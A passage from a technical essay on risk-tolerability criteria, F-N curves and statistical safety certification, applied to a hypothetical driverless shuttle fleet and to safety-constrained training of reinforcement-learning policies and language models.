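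### The worst-off person or the fewest deaths

Protecting the most exposed group can increase the total number of deaths. Suppose the operator of the hypothetical shuttle service can reduce traffic beside the depot only by sending vehicles along longer routes through the rest of the town:

| Routes | Yearly risk beside the depot | Yearly risk elsewhere | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
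| Present | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in a million | 1.0 |
| Partly diverted | 1 in 10,000 | 11 in a million | 1.2 |
| Fully diverted | 0.5 in 10,000 | 20 in a million | 2.0 |

The case for the present routes is that they kill the fewest people. Partial diversion would cause one more death every five years, and the person who died would have had no more say in the routing than the people beside the depot. Someone who did not know where in the town they lived would choose the present routes, because they give the lowest average risk.

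The case for partial diversion is based on what each person gains or loses. Diversion lowers each depot resident's yearly risk by 400 in a million and raises everyone else's by about 6 in a million, so nobody elsewhere loses nearly as much as a depot resident gains. Residents also know where they live, and those beside the depot bear half the deaths for a service the whole town uses. HSE noted the same imbalance in 1992 with dams, which endanger the people nearby and mostly benefit people further away.

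This argument weakens as the depot risk falls. A rule that always minimised the highest risk would choose full diversion, which adds 0.8 deaths a year to prevent 0.05 beside the depot. HSE's framework avoids both extremes, because its ceiling rules out the present routes and the comparison of costs and benefits then favours partial diversion. The graded penalty, applied to each group, also favours partial diversion, at £6.3 million a year compared with £12.1 million for full diversion.

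A ceiling can still give awkward results near the boundary. If the depot risk were 1.1 in 10,000, the operator might have to accept extra deaths elsewhere to reduce it slightly, but at 0.9 in 10,000 it would not. This is a good reason to treat HSE's figures as guidelines, as HSE does, and to look for a measure that protects the depot residents without moving the risk to others. Suppose a second depot gate, away from any houses, would prevent 0.4 deaths a year for £2 million. That is £5 million per death prevented, or 2.5 times the value of preventing a fatality. Above the ceiling, HSE's guidance suggests a factor of at least 10, so the operator could not refuse the gate as too expensive.

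## Can limits on accidents that kill many people be written as constraints on a policy?

A limit on each person's risk does not restrict how many people one accident can kill. In 1992 HSE gave the example of a supermarket near a hazardous plant. Each shopper spends so little time there that their individual risk is very small, but the shop is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. HSE therefore judges **societal risk**, the risk of accidents that kill several people at once, by separate criteria.

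A designer can write a limit on accidents that kill many people as a set of safety budgets, one for each size of accident. It is harder to decide what counts as one accident when every vehicle in a fleet runs the same software.

### Reading an F-N curve

Suppose the one death a year that the hypothetical shuttle service expects comes from four kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths, N | Frequency a year | Expected deaths a year | F(N), accidents a year with N or more deaths |
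|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9216 |
| Shuttle collides with a lorry | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.0216 |
| Shuttle drives off a bridge | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.015 | 0.0016 |
| Faulty update affects the brakes of the whole fleet | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Each entry in the last column is the sum of the frequencies from the bottom row up to that row. For example, F(10) is 0.0015 + 0.0001. An **F-N curve** plots F(N) against N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. A **criterion line** is a limit drawn on the same plot. An activity complies if its curve is on or below the line at every N.

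The two largest kinds of accident contribute only 2% of the expected deaths. If either became twice as frequent, it would use barely any more of a budget for total deaths.

### From Canvey Island to a criterion line

In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on Canvey Island, a community on the Thames surrounded by industrial installations. Parliament had discussed reports on the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after the operators made improvements. The hypothetical shuttle service meets the limit because F(50), its frequency of accidents killing 50 or more people, is 1 in 10,000 a year.

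HSE published a single point, so a line through it is an extrapolation. The usual one keeps the product of deaths and frequency constant at 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01:

F(N) ≤ 0.01/N

*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) traces this extension to HSE's COMAH guidance, which drew on a 1998 study by Ball and Floyd. The guidance set a second line 100 times lower than the upper one and treated risks below it as broadly acceptable. It described risks above the upper line as "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable. Stanley and colleagues suspect that HSE softened the term because its policy was not to enforce reductions in societal risk at that level.

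The point itself has also moved. In 1992 HSE described a limit for 500 deaths, not 50, at the same frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. That gives a line of 0.1/N, ten times looser than the newer one, although HSE traced both to Canvey Island. The difference matters for an offshore criterion from the same period, in which HSE proposed that the refuge on an oil or gas platform should fail less than once in 1,000 years. If failure killed all 100 people on board, that limit would lie on the older line and ten times above the newer one.

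The slope is a further choice. The general form is C/N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* describes α = 1 as risk neutral and α = 2 as risk averse, because accidents with ten times as many deaths must then be 100 times rarer. Dutch policy for industrial sites uses the steeper slope. Supporters of that slope argue that the public finds 1,000 deaths in one explosion worse than 1,000 separate deaths in traffic. The table compares the two slopes for lines drawn through HSE's 2001 point (the actual Dutch line has its own constant):

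| Deaths, N | Yearly limit, α = 1 | Yearly limit, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

The hypothetical shuttle service meets HSE's point but not the extended line of 0.01/N. Its F(10) is 1.6 times the limit, its F(4) almost nine times, and its F(1) 92 times. The last result reflects a fault in the extrapolation more than in the service. At N = 1, the line allows one fatal accident a century, while HSE's ceiling on individual risk would allow ten deaths a year among 100,000 residents. The operator would do better to apply the line only to accidents that kill ten or more people and to control smaller accidents through individual limits and the graded penalty.

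### Writing the line as constraints

The designer first chooses some severity levels N_k, such as 10, 50 and 100 deaths. For each level, the cost c_k is 1 when an accident kills N_k or more people and 0 otherwise. The expected total of c_k over a year is then F(N_k), and the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to F_π(N_k) ≤ F_k for every level k

The line sets the limits F_k at 0.001, 0.0002 and 0.0001 a year for these three levels. Each constraint is an ordinary cost budget with its own multiplier. The multipliers for 10 and 50 deaths both apply to an accident that kills 50 people, so the penalty rises in steps with the number of deaths.

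Between levels, the limits are looser than the line. An accident that kills 49 people counts only towards the limit for ten deaths, and that limit is nearly five times the line's value at 49. The designer can tighten the limits by adding levels, or by setting the limit at each level to the line's value at the next level up.

The same limits can apply to single trips as **chance constraints**, which cap the probability of an outcome instead of an average:

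P(deaths on a trip ≥ N_k) ≤ F_k ÷ trips a year

Over 10 million trips, the limit for an accident that kills 50 people is 2 in 100 billion per trip. At such low frequencies, the expected number of accidents almost equals the probability of at least one.

Chance constraints are harder to enforce if an accident unfolds over several steps, for instance when a shuttle hits one group of people and then another. No single step then shows whether the total number of deaths has reached N_k. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) addresses this by including the remaining allowance in the state. If a trip starts with an allowance of nine deaths and four people die, the allowance falls to five. The algorithm can then calculate the probability of exceeding the allowance by working backwards from the end of the trip. The probability at each step is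 the average of the probabilities at the possible next states, with the allowance reduced by any deaths on the way.

Lu and Yi also build in caution by rounding costs up and allowances down, and by assuming the worst transition probabilities that are consistent with the data. If no policy passes a slightly stricter version of the limits, the algorithm returns "unresolved". Their formula discounts later costs, so a death late in a trip would count as less than one, which does not suit an F-N curve. Their main guarantee also covers only models small enough to list every state, and the amount of data it requires grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which a policy must beat the limit. A policy cannot beat a limit of 2 in 100 billion by more than 2 in 100 billion, so 1/ρ² would be at least 10²¹. Limits this low have to rest on indirect estimates of rare events.

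Other methods replace the probability with something easier to train on. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an ordinary cost budget. If a run has T + 1 steps and the allowed probability of harm is δ, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Keeping the expected total at or below zero limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, so the probability of any unsafe step cannot exceed δ. The budget can be stricter than necessary. If 1 run in 1,000 is unsafe for 20 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.02, and the policy fails a limit of 0.01 although the probability of harm is 0.001.

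*SteinGate* (2026) describes a "soft threshold", a smooth function that can replace the probability of exceeding a cost limit. Training can then respond to small improvements near the limit, but the designer still has to check afterwards how often the policy actually exceeds it.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that each policy it selects has an *expected* cost within the budget. This is not a chance constraint on the cost of a run, because the probability refers to whether learning succeeds. Individual runs may still exceed the budget by any amount.

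### The link to stochastic dominance

Statisticians call a random cost X stochastically smaller than Y, in the first-order sense, if P(X ≥ n) ≤ P(Y ≥ n) for every n. Suppose Y describes an imaginary activity whose F-N curve runs exactly along the criterion line. A policy meets the criterion at every N if its accidents are stochastically smaller than those of this activity.

*Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2012) shows how to solve decision problems with constraints of this general kind. It describes a policy by its occupation measure, the long-run share of time the policy spends in each combination of state and action. Dominance constraints are linear in that measure, so a linear program can find the best policy. The severity-level constraints are linear for the same reason, since each F(N_k) is the average of a cost that depends on one step.

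For costs, Haskell and Jain used a weaker comparison than an F-N line requires. It is called the increasing convex order, and it requires

E[max(X − η, 0)] ≤ E[max(Y − η, 0)] for every threshold η

Each side is the expected number of deaths beyond the first η. On an F-N plot, this equals the sum of F(N) over all N above η, so a policy may exceed the line at one severity if it is far enough below it at higher ones. Suppose the benchmark follows 0.01/N up to 100 deaths and stops there, and a policy's only accident kills 50 people with a frequency of 0.0003 a year. That frequency is 50% above the F-N line at 50 deaths. The policy still passes the weaker test, with 0.015 expected deaths a year against the benchmark's 0.052 when η is zero, and 0.0003 against 0.007 when η is 49.

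The weaker test has one advantage for training. Haskell and Jain found that their constraint acts as a penalty on outcomes. When the outcomes are losses, the penalty is convex, so each additional death in an accident adds at least as much to it as the one before. Under the severity-level constraints, raising the death toll from 10 to 49 adds no penalty, and the fiftieth death adds another multiplier to it.

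*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied dominance to language models by comparing the harmfulness of a model's responses with that of a reference model's, usually the same model before this stage of training. Its method gave less harmful responses than Safe RLHF while remaining competitive on helpfulness. However, it enforces a relaxed version of dominance, which adds up the improvement wherever the new model is less harmful and ignores any deterioration elsewhere. Large gains on ordinary responses could therefore hide an increase in harm from the worst ones. The designer can give more weight to the most harmful responses, but unlike an F-N line, this does not set a fixed limit for each severity.

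### Would an expected-death budget be enough?

A sufficiently low budget for expected deaths keeps a policy under the whole line without other constraints. Accidents that kill N or more people happen F(N) times a year on average, so they cause at least N × F(N) expected deaths a year. This cannot exceed the total expected deaths a year, so if a policy causes at most 0.01 expected deaths a year, F(N) is at most 0.01/N for every N.

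With a budget of 0.05 expected deaths a year, the guarantee disappears. Two policies can each use the whole budget and get opposite results:

- One policy's risk runs exactly along the line for every N up to 83. Its expected deaths are 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/83), which is about 0.05, and it complies.
- The other policy's only accident kills 100 people, with a frequency of 5 in 10,000 a year. It breaks the line fivefold.

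If the hypothetical shuttle service relied on its total death budget alone to comply, it would have to cut expected deaths from 1 a year to 0.01, which would mean preventing nearly every collision with a pedestrian. It would do better to add a second budget of 0.01 a year for deaths in accidents that kill ten or more, which would enforce the line from ten deaths upwards. The service now expects 0.02 such deaths a year, so it would have to halve them. This is stricter than the line itself, which only requires F(10) to fall from 0.0016 to 0.001.

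### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the reasoning in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. A system's "intolerability" v is the highest value of F(n)/C(n) over all n, where C(n) is the criterion line, and the system passes if v is at most 1. Choosing the system with the lowest v is a minimax rule, which minimises the worst ratio and ignores the rest of the curve.

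A minimax rule can reject a policy that causes far fewer expected deaths than one it accepts. Suppose the limit on the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is 0.01/N. One policy is exactly at this limit for every N up to 83, so it passes, with about 0.05 expected deaths a year. Another policy can cause only one kind of accident, which kills 50 people and has a frequency of 0.00022 a year. It causes 0.011 expected deaths a year, less than a quarter as many, but it fails because its frequency is 10% above the limit of 0.0002 for 50 deaths.

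Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious problem. They thought that if two systems are each just tolerable, the pair should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. In their counterexample, each system has a line of 1/n. System 1 has an accident that kills 10 people every 10 years, and System 2 has one that kills 100 every 100 years, so each has a v of 1. Together they have a line of 2/n and a v of 0.55, which appears comfortably safe.

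The same arithmetic can let two systems that fail separately pass when they are assessed together. If both accidents were 50% more frequent, each system would have a v of 1.5 and fail, but the combined system would have a v of about 0.83 and pass. An operator with two failing fleets could therefore comply just by counting them as one.

One reply is that the line should be set for the community at risk and should not double when a second system is added. With a fixed line, adding a system can never turn a failure into a pass, because it can only raise the F-N curve. Two systems that pass separately may fail together. Evans and Verlander's two systems would, because their combined F(10) is 0.11 and the limit is 0.1. Failing them together is reasonable if the limit is meant to cover everything that threatens the same people.

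A fixed line does not resolve the complaint about ignoring the rest of the curve. In 2001, HSE defended the method on practical grounds, acknowledging drawbacks but saying that "in the absence of much else it has proved a helpful tool". Dam regulators still use it too. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F-N charts are the most widely used societal-risk criteria among jurisdictions that explicitly consider risk in dam safety decisions.

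Evans and Verlander preferred to minimise expected "disutility", meaning average harm. For a trained policy, this means assigning a disutility u(n) to each accident that kills n people. A designer who considers one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each can make u(n) rise faster than n. Disutilities add up across systems, which removes the inconsistency, but they set no upper limit on how often an accident of any given size can happen. The designer could use u(n) in the graded penalty to compare policies and keep a fixed F-N line as a ceiling. A policy just above the line would still fail, even if it caused fewer deaths than one below it.

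### What counts as one accident in a fleet?

HSE's criterion covers one event from "a single major industrial activity", meaning an activity for which assessors judge the risk as a whole. HSE's examples include all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a cross-country pipeline, and a railway line that carries dangerous goods. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. A driverless fleet is also very different from Canvey Island, so the fleet's regulator would have to justify the figure again.

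Hartford, in *Tolerability of risk and ALARP*, found that dam-safety bodies that borrowed HSE's framework typically did not address the difference between its original context and their own. J. D. Rimington, the framework's principal architect, advised him that it assumes a "malleable" risk, one that the operator can keep reducing. A dam is hard to alter once built, whereas software is easy to alter, so a vehicle fleet is a better candidate for continual risk reduction. But an update that fixes a fault in every vehicle overnight can also introduce a new one.

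Suppose an update makes the hypothetical shuttles 1,000 times more dangerous. The expected toll would then be about 2.7 deaths a day, in separate collisions across the town. If each collision counts as its own accident, the limit for 50 deaths never applies, however many people die in total. If the faulty update counts as the accident, its size depends on how quickly the operator withdraws it. The update would kill about 3 people if withdrawn after one day and about 50 if withdrawn after 18 days.

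Counting all deaths from one fault as a single accident is the better rule, because one decision could have prevented them all. But the rule needs a time limit. A fleet that is slightly worse at detecting cyclists in the rain might kill five people a year for ten years, and few would call that a single accident with 50 deaths. Any cut-off, such as a month, would be partly arbitrary, and the operator should not choose it.

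A constraint on single trips cannot account for a shared fault, because expected deaths per trip are the same whether 50 people die in one bad month or in 50 unrelated accidents over many years. The operator has to apply the limit to each software release. If F(50), the frequency of accidents that kill at least 50 people, had to stay below 1 in 5,000 per year and the operator issued 20 updates a year, each update could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such an accident.

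### Dividing a fleet into units that each pass

A company could try to avoid the criterion by assessing each town separately. Suppose it runs the hypothetical shuttle service in ten towns, all on the same software. In each town, a faulty update would kill 50 people with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, which is within the limit. But the update would reach all ten towns at once, causing a single accident with 500 deaths at the same frequency, which is five times what the 0.01/N line allows for that many deaths.

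Applying one fixed line to the whole company causes a different problem, because if two compliant companies merged, the combined company might exceed the line although nobody's risk had changed. A company serving 100 towns would also have to be far safer per trip than one serving a single town.

A government advisory committee met a similar difficulty when it studied the transport of dangerous substances, as HSE described in 1992. It compared individual road and rail routes with the Canvey Island line, so that no community near a route would face a higher societal risk than Canvey's. For the total risk from road and rail across the country, it used a "scrutiny level", which was the risk per tonne at Canvey Island multiplied by the tonnage that Britain handled. Risks near a scrutiny level called for a special study to check that operators were taking every reasonably practicable precaution.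 The committee could not decide whether the national level should also mark what was intolerable.

Regulators could treat fleets in the same way, setting a fixed limit for each town and a national scrutiny level that rises with the number of trips. They would assess faults shared by several towns at the national level, counting all the deaths each fault could cause.

Within one fleet, the operator also has to divide the limit among different causes of accident. Stanley and colleagues describe a common rule in the chemical industry, which assumes that a site has ten similar accident scenarios and gives each a tenth of the site's limit. Under that rule, each cause of a 50-death accident in the hypothetical shuttle service could have a frequency of at most 1 in 50,000 a year. The faulty update would exceed its share fivefold, although the service as a whole would meet its limit. Stanley and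 colleagues accept that the number of scenarios will often not be ten. An operator with only one plausible cause could reasonably give it a larger share.

Warg and colleagues proposed a similar structure for automated driving, the Quantitative Risk Norm. It sorts harm into consequence classes and gives each class its own frequency budget, which the designer divides among the types of incident that can cause that harm. If the classes were numbers of deaths, matching an F-N line would require smaller budgets for the less deadly classes, because F(N) also includes every larger accident. If the line limits F(10) to 0.001 a year and the budget for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 0.0002, the budget for accidents that kill 10 to 49 can be at most 0.0008.

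## How can a ceiling be enforced when the risk is only estimated?

A policy's true risk is an average over every trip it could make, so an operator can only estimate it from observed trips. A dangerous policy may by luck look safe over a few thousand trips. Some machine-learning algorithms therefore release a policy only when the data make it implausible that its risk exceeds the ceiling. British regulators have faced the same problem with chemical plants and reactors for decades, and they handle it by combining statistics with deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

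### Two probabilities

Suppose the hypothetical shuttle service sets a ceiling of 0.01 harmful events per trip, where a harmful event is a stop sharp enough to throw a standing passenger off balance. If each trip counts as either harmful or harmless, the operator wants to keep the probability of a harmful trip at or below 0.01.

A second probability, δ, describes the approval procedure. It is the highest permitted chance that the procedure approves a policy whose true risk exceeds the ceiling. The requirement is:

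Pr(J_c(π) ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ

The ceiling d is 0.01 here, and δ is often 0.05. The policy π is random because an algorithm chooses it from data that could have turned out differently. Lowering d makes the shuttles safer, while lowering δ makes the operator's claim about them more reliable.

δ bounds the chance that the procedure will approve an unsafe policy. This differs from the chance that an approved policy is unsafe. If an engineer submits only unsafe policies, every policy the procedure approves is unsafe, even though it approves no more than 5% of them.

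### From logged trips to an approval

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, set out a procedure that meets this kind of requirement. They placed a lower limit on reward, and an upper limit on cost works in the same way:

1. Split the logged trips into a training set and a test set. Thomas and his co-authors put a fifth of the data in the training set.
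2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that earns a high reward and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Use the test set to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. The method must give a bound at or above the true cost with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if the bound is no higher than d. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split is necessary because a search through many policies tends to pick one that did well on the data by chance. Even with two policies, testing both on the same data and releasing whichever passes can double the error rate to 2δ.

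*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) generalised the idea to "Seldonian" algorithms. The designer guarantees the algorithm's error rate, and the user then defines harm and chooses δ. In simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes, where harm was defined as dangerously low blood sugar, a standard algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made such episodes more common, although its reward function penalised them. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data. However, the framework offers no protection against harms that the user did not define.

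"No solution found" counts as safe in the mathematics, but the operator still has to run something, and the existing policy may also be unsafe. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examined 432 choices between a current program and two proposed edits to it. In 25 cases, none of the three passed all 24 tests. Keeping the current program in those cases left an unsafe program in place 14 times and an otherwise incorrect one 11 times, while returning to the original program gave a correct one every time. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lines of descent, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent cases would be. The operator of the hypothetical shuttle service would still be wise to keep an older, slower policy that has passed its own test, or to be ready to suspend the service.

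*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but cannot regulate one that someone else has trained, such as a policy an operator buys from a supplier. The paper's method controls the expected risk of such a policy instead, which gives less protection against an unlucky set of data.

### Judging a policy by another policy's trips

A new policy has no trips of its own. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimated its performance from runs by an older policy, using a method called importance weighting. Each trip gets the weight

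w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) ÷ π_old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T|s_T) ÷ π_old(a_T|s_T)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. Trips that the new policy would make more often count for more. The weighted average is correct on average, provided that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take.

Multiplying so many ratios makes the estimate unstable, because on long trips a few very large weights determine the result. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.5 at every step and the new one with probability 0.6. Each ratio is then 1.2 or 0.8, and its variance is 0.04. Over T steps, the variance of the product is 1.04^T − 1, which is about 1.2 for 20 steps and about 2,550 for 200.

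Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated car that has to climb a hill in 20 steps. True performance had to lie between 0 and 1. A single weighted result could in theory reach about 2.5 billion, although the largest in 100,000 runs was 316. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends on the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of minus 5.8 million, which is useless because performance cannot fall below 0. Capping the large values before averaging raised the lower bound to 0.154, close to the sample average of 0.191.

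Capping large weighted values can only reduce their average. This keeps a lower bound on reward valid, but it would make a policy look safer than it is if the values were costs. A designer who wants to limit cost should therefore scale it to lie between 0 and 1, define performance as 1 minus cost, and find a lower bound on performance.

Even so, the method works poorly for rare harm. With 10,000 trips of 20 steps each, variation in the weights alone would give the estimate in the braking example a standard error of about 0.011, which is larger than the ceiling. The hypothetical shuttle operator would do better to collect data from the new policy itself, in simulation, on a test track or on supervised trips.

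### The same results under two bounds

Suppose the candidate makes 10,000 supervised trips, of which 50 include a harmful event. The observed rate is 0.005, half the ceiling. With δ = 0.05 and n trips, Hoeffding's upper bound is:

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n) = 0.005 + √(ln 20 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.017

The candidate fails under Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative because it holds for any distribution of costs between 0 and 1. Here every cost is exactly 0 or 1, so a tighter, exact binomial bound applies. This bound is the true rate at which 50 or fewer events in 10,000 trips would happen only 5% of the time. It is about 0.0063, so the candidate passes. A bound based on the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, gives almost the same figure.

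| Test results | Hoeffding's bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 events in 10,000 trips | 0.017, fails | 0.0063, passes |
| 500 events in 100,000 trips | 0.0089, passes | 0.0054, passes |

A third common choice, the bound from Student's t-test, assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. It gives 0.0062 for the first row, but it is unreliable when harm is very rare. If no harmful event happens in the test, the sample standard deviation and the bound are both zero, so the candidate would pass any ceiling after a handful of trips.

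Because the operator carries the burden of proof, policies under the ceiling can fail too. The exact test allows at most 83 events in 10,000 trips, so a policy with a true rate of 0.009 would pass only about a quarter of the time. With 100,000 trips, it would pass about 95% of the time. A policy with a true rate of 0.012 has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the 10,000-trip test, so the mistakes that δ allows are mostly policies just over the ceiling.

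### High-confidence limits in language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety test of this kind to Safe RLHF, which limits only a language model's average harmfulness score. The method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate model to keep its average score, plus a margin for sampling error, below the limit. It then scores the candidate's responses to prompts kept out of training, and releases the model only if a t-test bound on the average is within the limit.

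The HC-RLHF study trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, using reward and cost models built from a public dataset with separate human labels for helpfulness and harmfulness. For the Llama model, it used a training set of 72,000 examples, reserved 4,000 for the safety test, and tried five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each setting had only one run. In a comparison of responses to 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF by 55 to 30 for helpfulness and 46 to 29 for harmlessness, with the rest tied.

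To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues set δ at 0.1 and trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples. None of the 30 models was unsafe. If the runs were independent, an exact 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

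The guarantee covers a learned score, so it is weaker than a guarantee about harm itself. The cost model learns from pairs of responses in which people marked one as more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would leave those comparisons unchanged but could push a model over a limit of zero. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the scores of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these out. Pandit and colleagues found that training on comparisons can give unsafe scores to responses that people had labelled safe. They replaced the comparisons with a classifier trained on absolute labels, which gives the limit a fixed meaning.

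A more recent method limits how often safety gets worse during fine-tuning. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen-3.5 models for sentiment analysis, news classification and school mathematics, on data in which half the examples were harmful. The method allowed training to make the model noticeably less likely to give the desired safe response on at most 5% of 5,000 safety examples. They report that the method consistently outperformed the existing defences they tested.

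That 5% is the quantity the method limits, and the method has no δ. The limit applies to the examples the model trains on, so it does not show how the model would do on others. For 95% confidence that the true failure share is below 5%, a developer would need 5,000 new examples with no more than about 224 failures (4.5%).

### Changed conditions and repeated tests

All these bounds assume that the test trips resemble the trips after release. If the hypothetical shuttle service measured a rate of 0.005 in summer and ice tripled it, the winter rate would be 0.015, well above the ceiling. The bounds also treat trips as independent, but 10,000 trips in one dry week on the same software are much less informative than 10,000 spread over a year. With language models, users may deliberately change the conditions. Chittepu and colleagues warn that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection,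 and that prompts rare in training may become common.

Earlier tests may also stop applying when the system changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the balance between reward and cost while a model generates its response, without changing the model's weights. A test of the original model would not cover the adjusted one.

The chance of approving an unsafe update also grows with the number of updates tested. If the hypothetical shuttle service tested 20 updates a year on fresh data, and all 20 were slightly over the ceiling, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64%. The probability of approving at least one unsafe policy in k tests can be as high as k × δ. (Thomas and colleagues give 2δ for k rounds, which is right only when k is 2.) To keep the yearly figure at 5%, the operator could set δ at 0.0025 for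 each update. This raises the exact bound for 50 events in 10,000 trips only from 0.0063 to 0.0073. The operator must count every candidate it tests, including those that fail.

### Deaths too rare to observe

Sharp stops are common enough to count, but deaths are not. Even if nobody died, the hypothetical shuttle service, with its 10 million trips a year, would need this long to show with 95% confidence that a policy met each limit:

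| Limit | Time without a death or accident |
|---|---|
| Ceiling for the whole town, 10 deaths a year | 3.6 months |
| Ceiling for the 1,000 people beside the depot, 0.1 deaths a year | 30 years |
| Broadly acceptable boundary for the whole town, 0.1 deaths a year | 30 years |
| Accidents that kill 50 or more people, 1 in 5,000 a year | 15,000 years |

The first figure looks manageable, but the public would have to ride in the untested vehicles for 3.6 months before anyone could approve them.

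Counting near misses instead of deaths shortens the wait, but it requires assuming how many near misses occur for each death. At the earlier ratio of 1,000 to 1, the ceiling of 1 death per million trips becomes 1 near miss per 1,000 trips. If a candidate has one near miss in 10,000 supervised trips, the exact 95% upper bound is about 0.00047 near misses per trip, which is under half the limit, so the candidate passes. But a candidate that drives faster may have fewer near misses for each death. If the true ratio were below about 470 to 1, the same result would no longer show that the candidate was within the ceiling. The 95% confidence level does not account for error in the assumed ratio.

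Developers can look for rare harm in a language model another way, because they can calculate the exact probability of any response. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) finds the exact binomial interval inadequate for rare harm. Its method searches the tree of possible responses for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of harm, since any harmful responses the search missed could only increase it. A developer can therefore use the total to prove that a model breaks a limit, but not that it complies with one.

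### How British regulators handle uncertainty

HSE distinguishes uncertainty, where assessors know which factors matter but not how likely or serious the effects are, from ignorance, where they are unaware of some of the factors. Statistics cannot correct for ignorance, so HSE addresses it by consulting people from many disciplines and publishing its thinking early enough for others to object.

HSE distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty. One comes from sparse data, which HSE handles with confidence limits. Another is doubt about the model that connects the data to the harm, such as an engineer's assumptions about how a crack grows in a pressure vessel, and for this HSE relies on peer review, rival hypotheses and expert judgement. δ covers only the uncertainty from sparse data. The ratio of near misses to deaths is a modelling assumption, and a bigger sample of near misses would not test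 it.

When there is good reason to fear serious harm but too little knowledge to estimate the risk, HSE applies the precautionary principle. Under the 1992 United Nations version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where damage may be serious or irreversible. HSE's assessors construct scenarios, which may range from the most likely worst case to the worst case possible, and the less the assessors know, the more pessimistic the scenario. For example, they may assume that a chemical suspected of causing cancer does cause it, which brings the chemical under very strict controls. HSE also gives more weight to consequences that could affect future generations. It does not accept a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of no risk, although it concedes that finding nothing after a long and thorough search may suggest there is none.

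A faulty update to the whole fleet calls for this treatment. The earlier figure of 1 in 10,000 a year for the hypothetical shuttle service could not come from experience, so the operator would have to assume that such an update gets through and then show how quickly it could detect and withdraw the update.

ONR normally expects a nuclear safety case to use cautious data and assumptions, and to include several independent arguments so that it does not depend on any one. But it warns that pessimism can make a plant less safe when the operator is looking for improvements. A severe accident analysis based on worst-case assumptions throughout may show no benefit from any further measure.

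The hypothetical shuttle service's lorry collision, with four deaths and a frequency of 0.02 a year, shows how this happens. An analyst who assumed nobody could survive such a crash would conclude seat belts were worthless. If belts would save two of the four people, they would prevent 0.04 deaths a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the operator would then have to spend up to £240,000 a year on them. So the operator needs a cautious estimate to compare with the ceiling and a realistic one to choose between measures.

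Realistic estimates can miss what ONR calls a cliff edge, where a small change in an assumption makes the consequences far worse. For example, a shuttle's brakes may stop it in time at the expected road grip but not when the grip is slightly lower. ONR expects operators to look for cliff edges by varying their assumptions.

### When better evidence is itself required

Passing the test shows only that a policy's risk is probably below the ceiling. Like a plain cost budget, the test does not distinguish between a candidate with 50 harmful events in 10,000 trips and one with 30, so the operator still has to compare them under ALARP.

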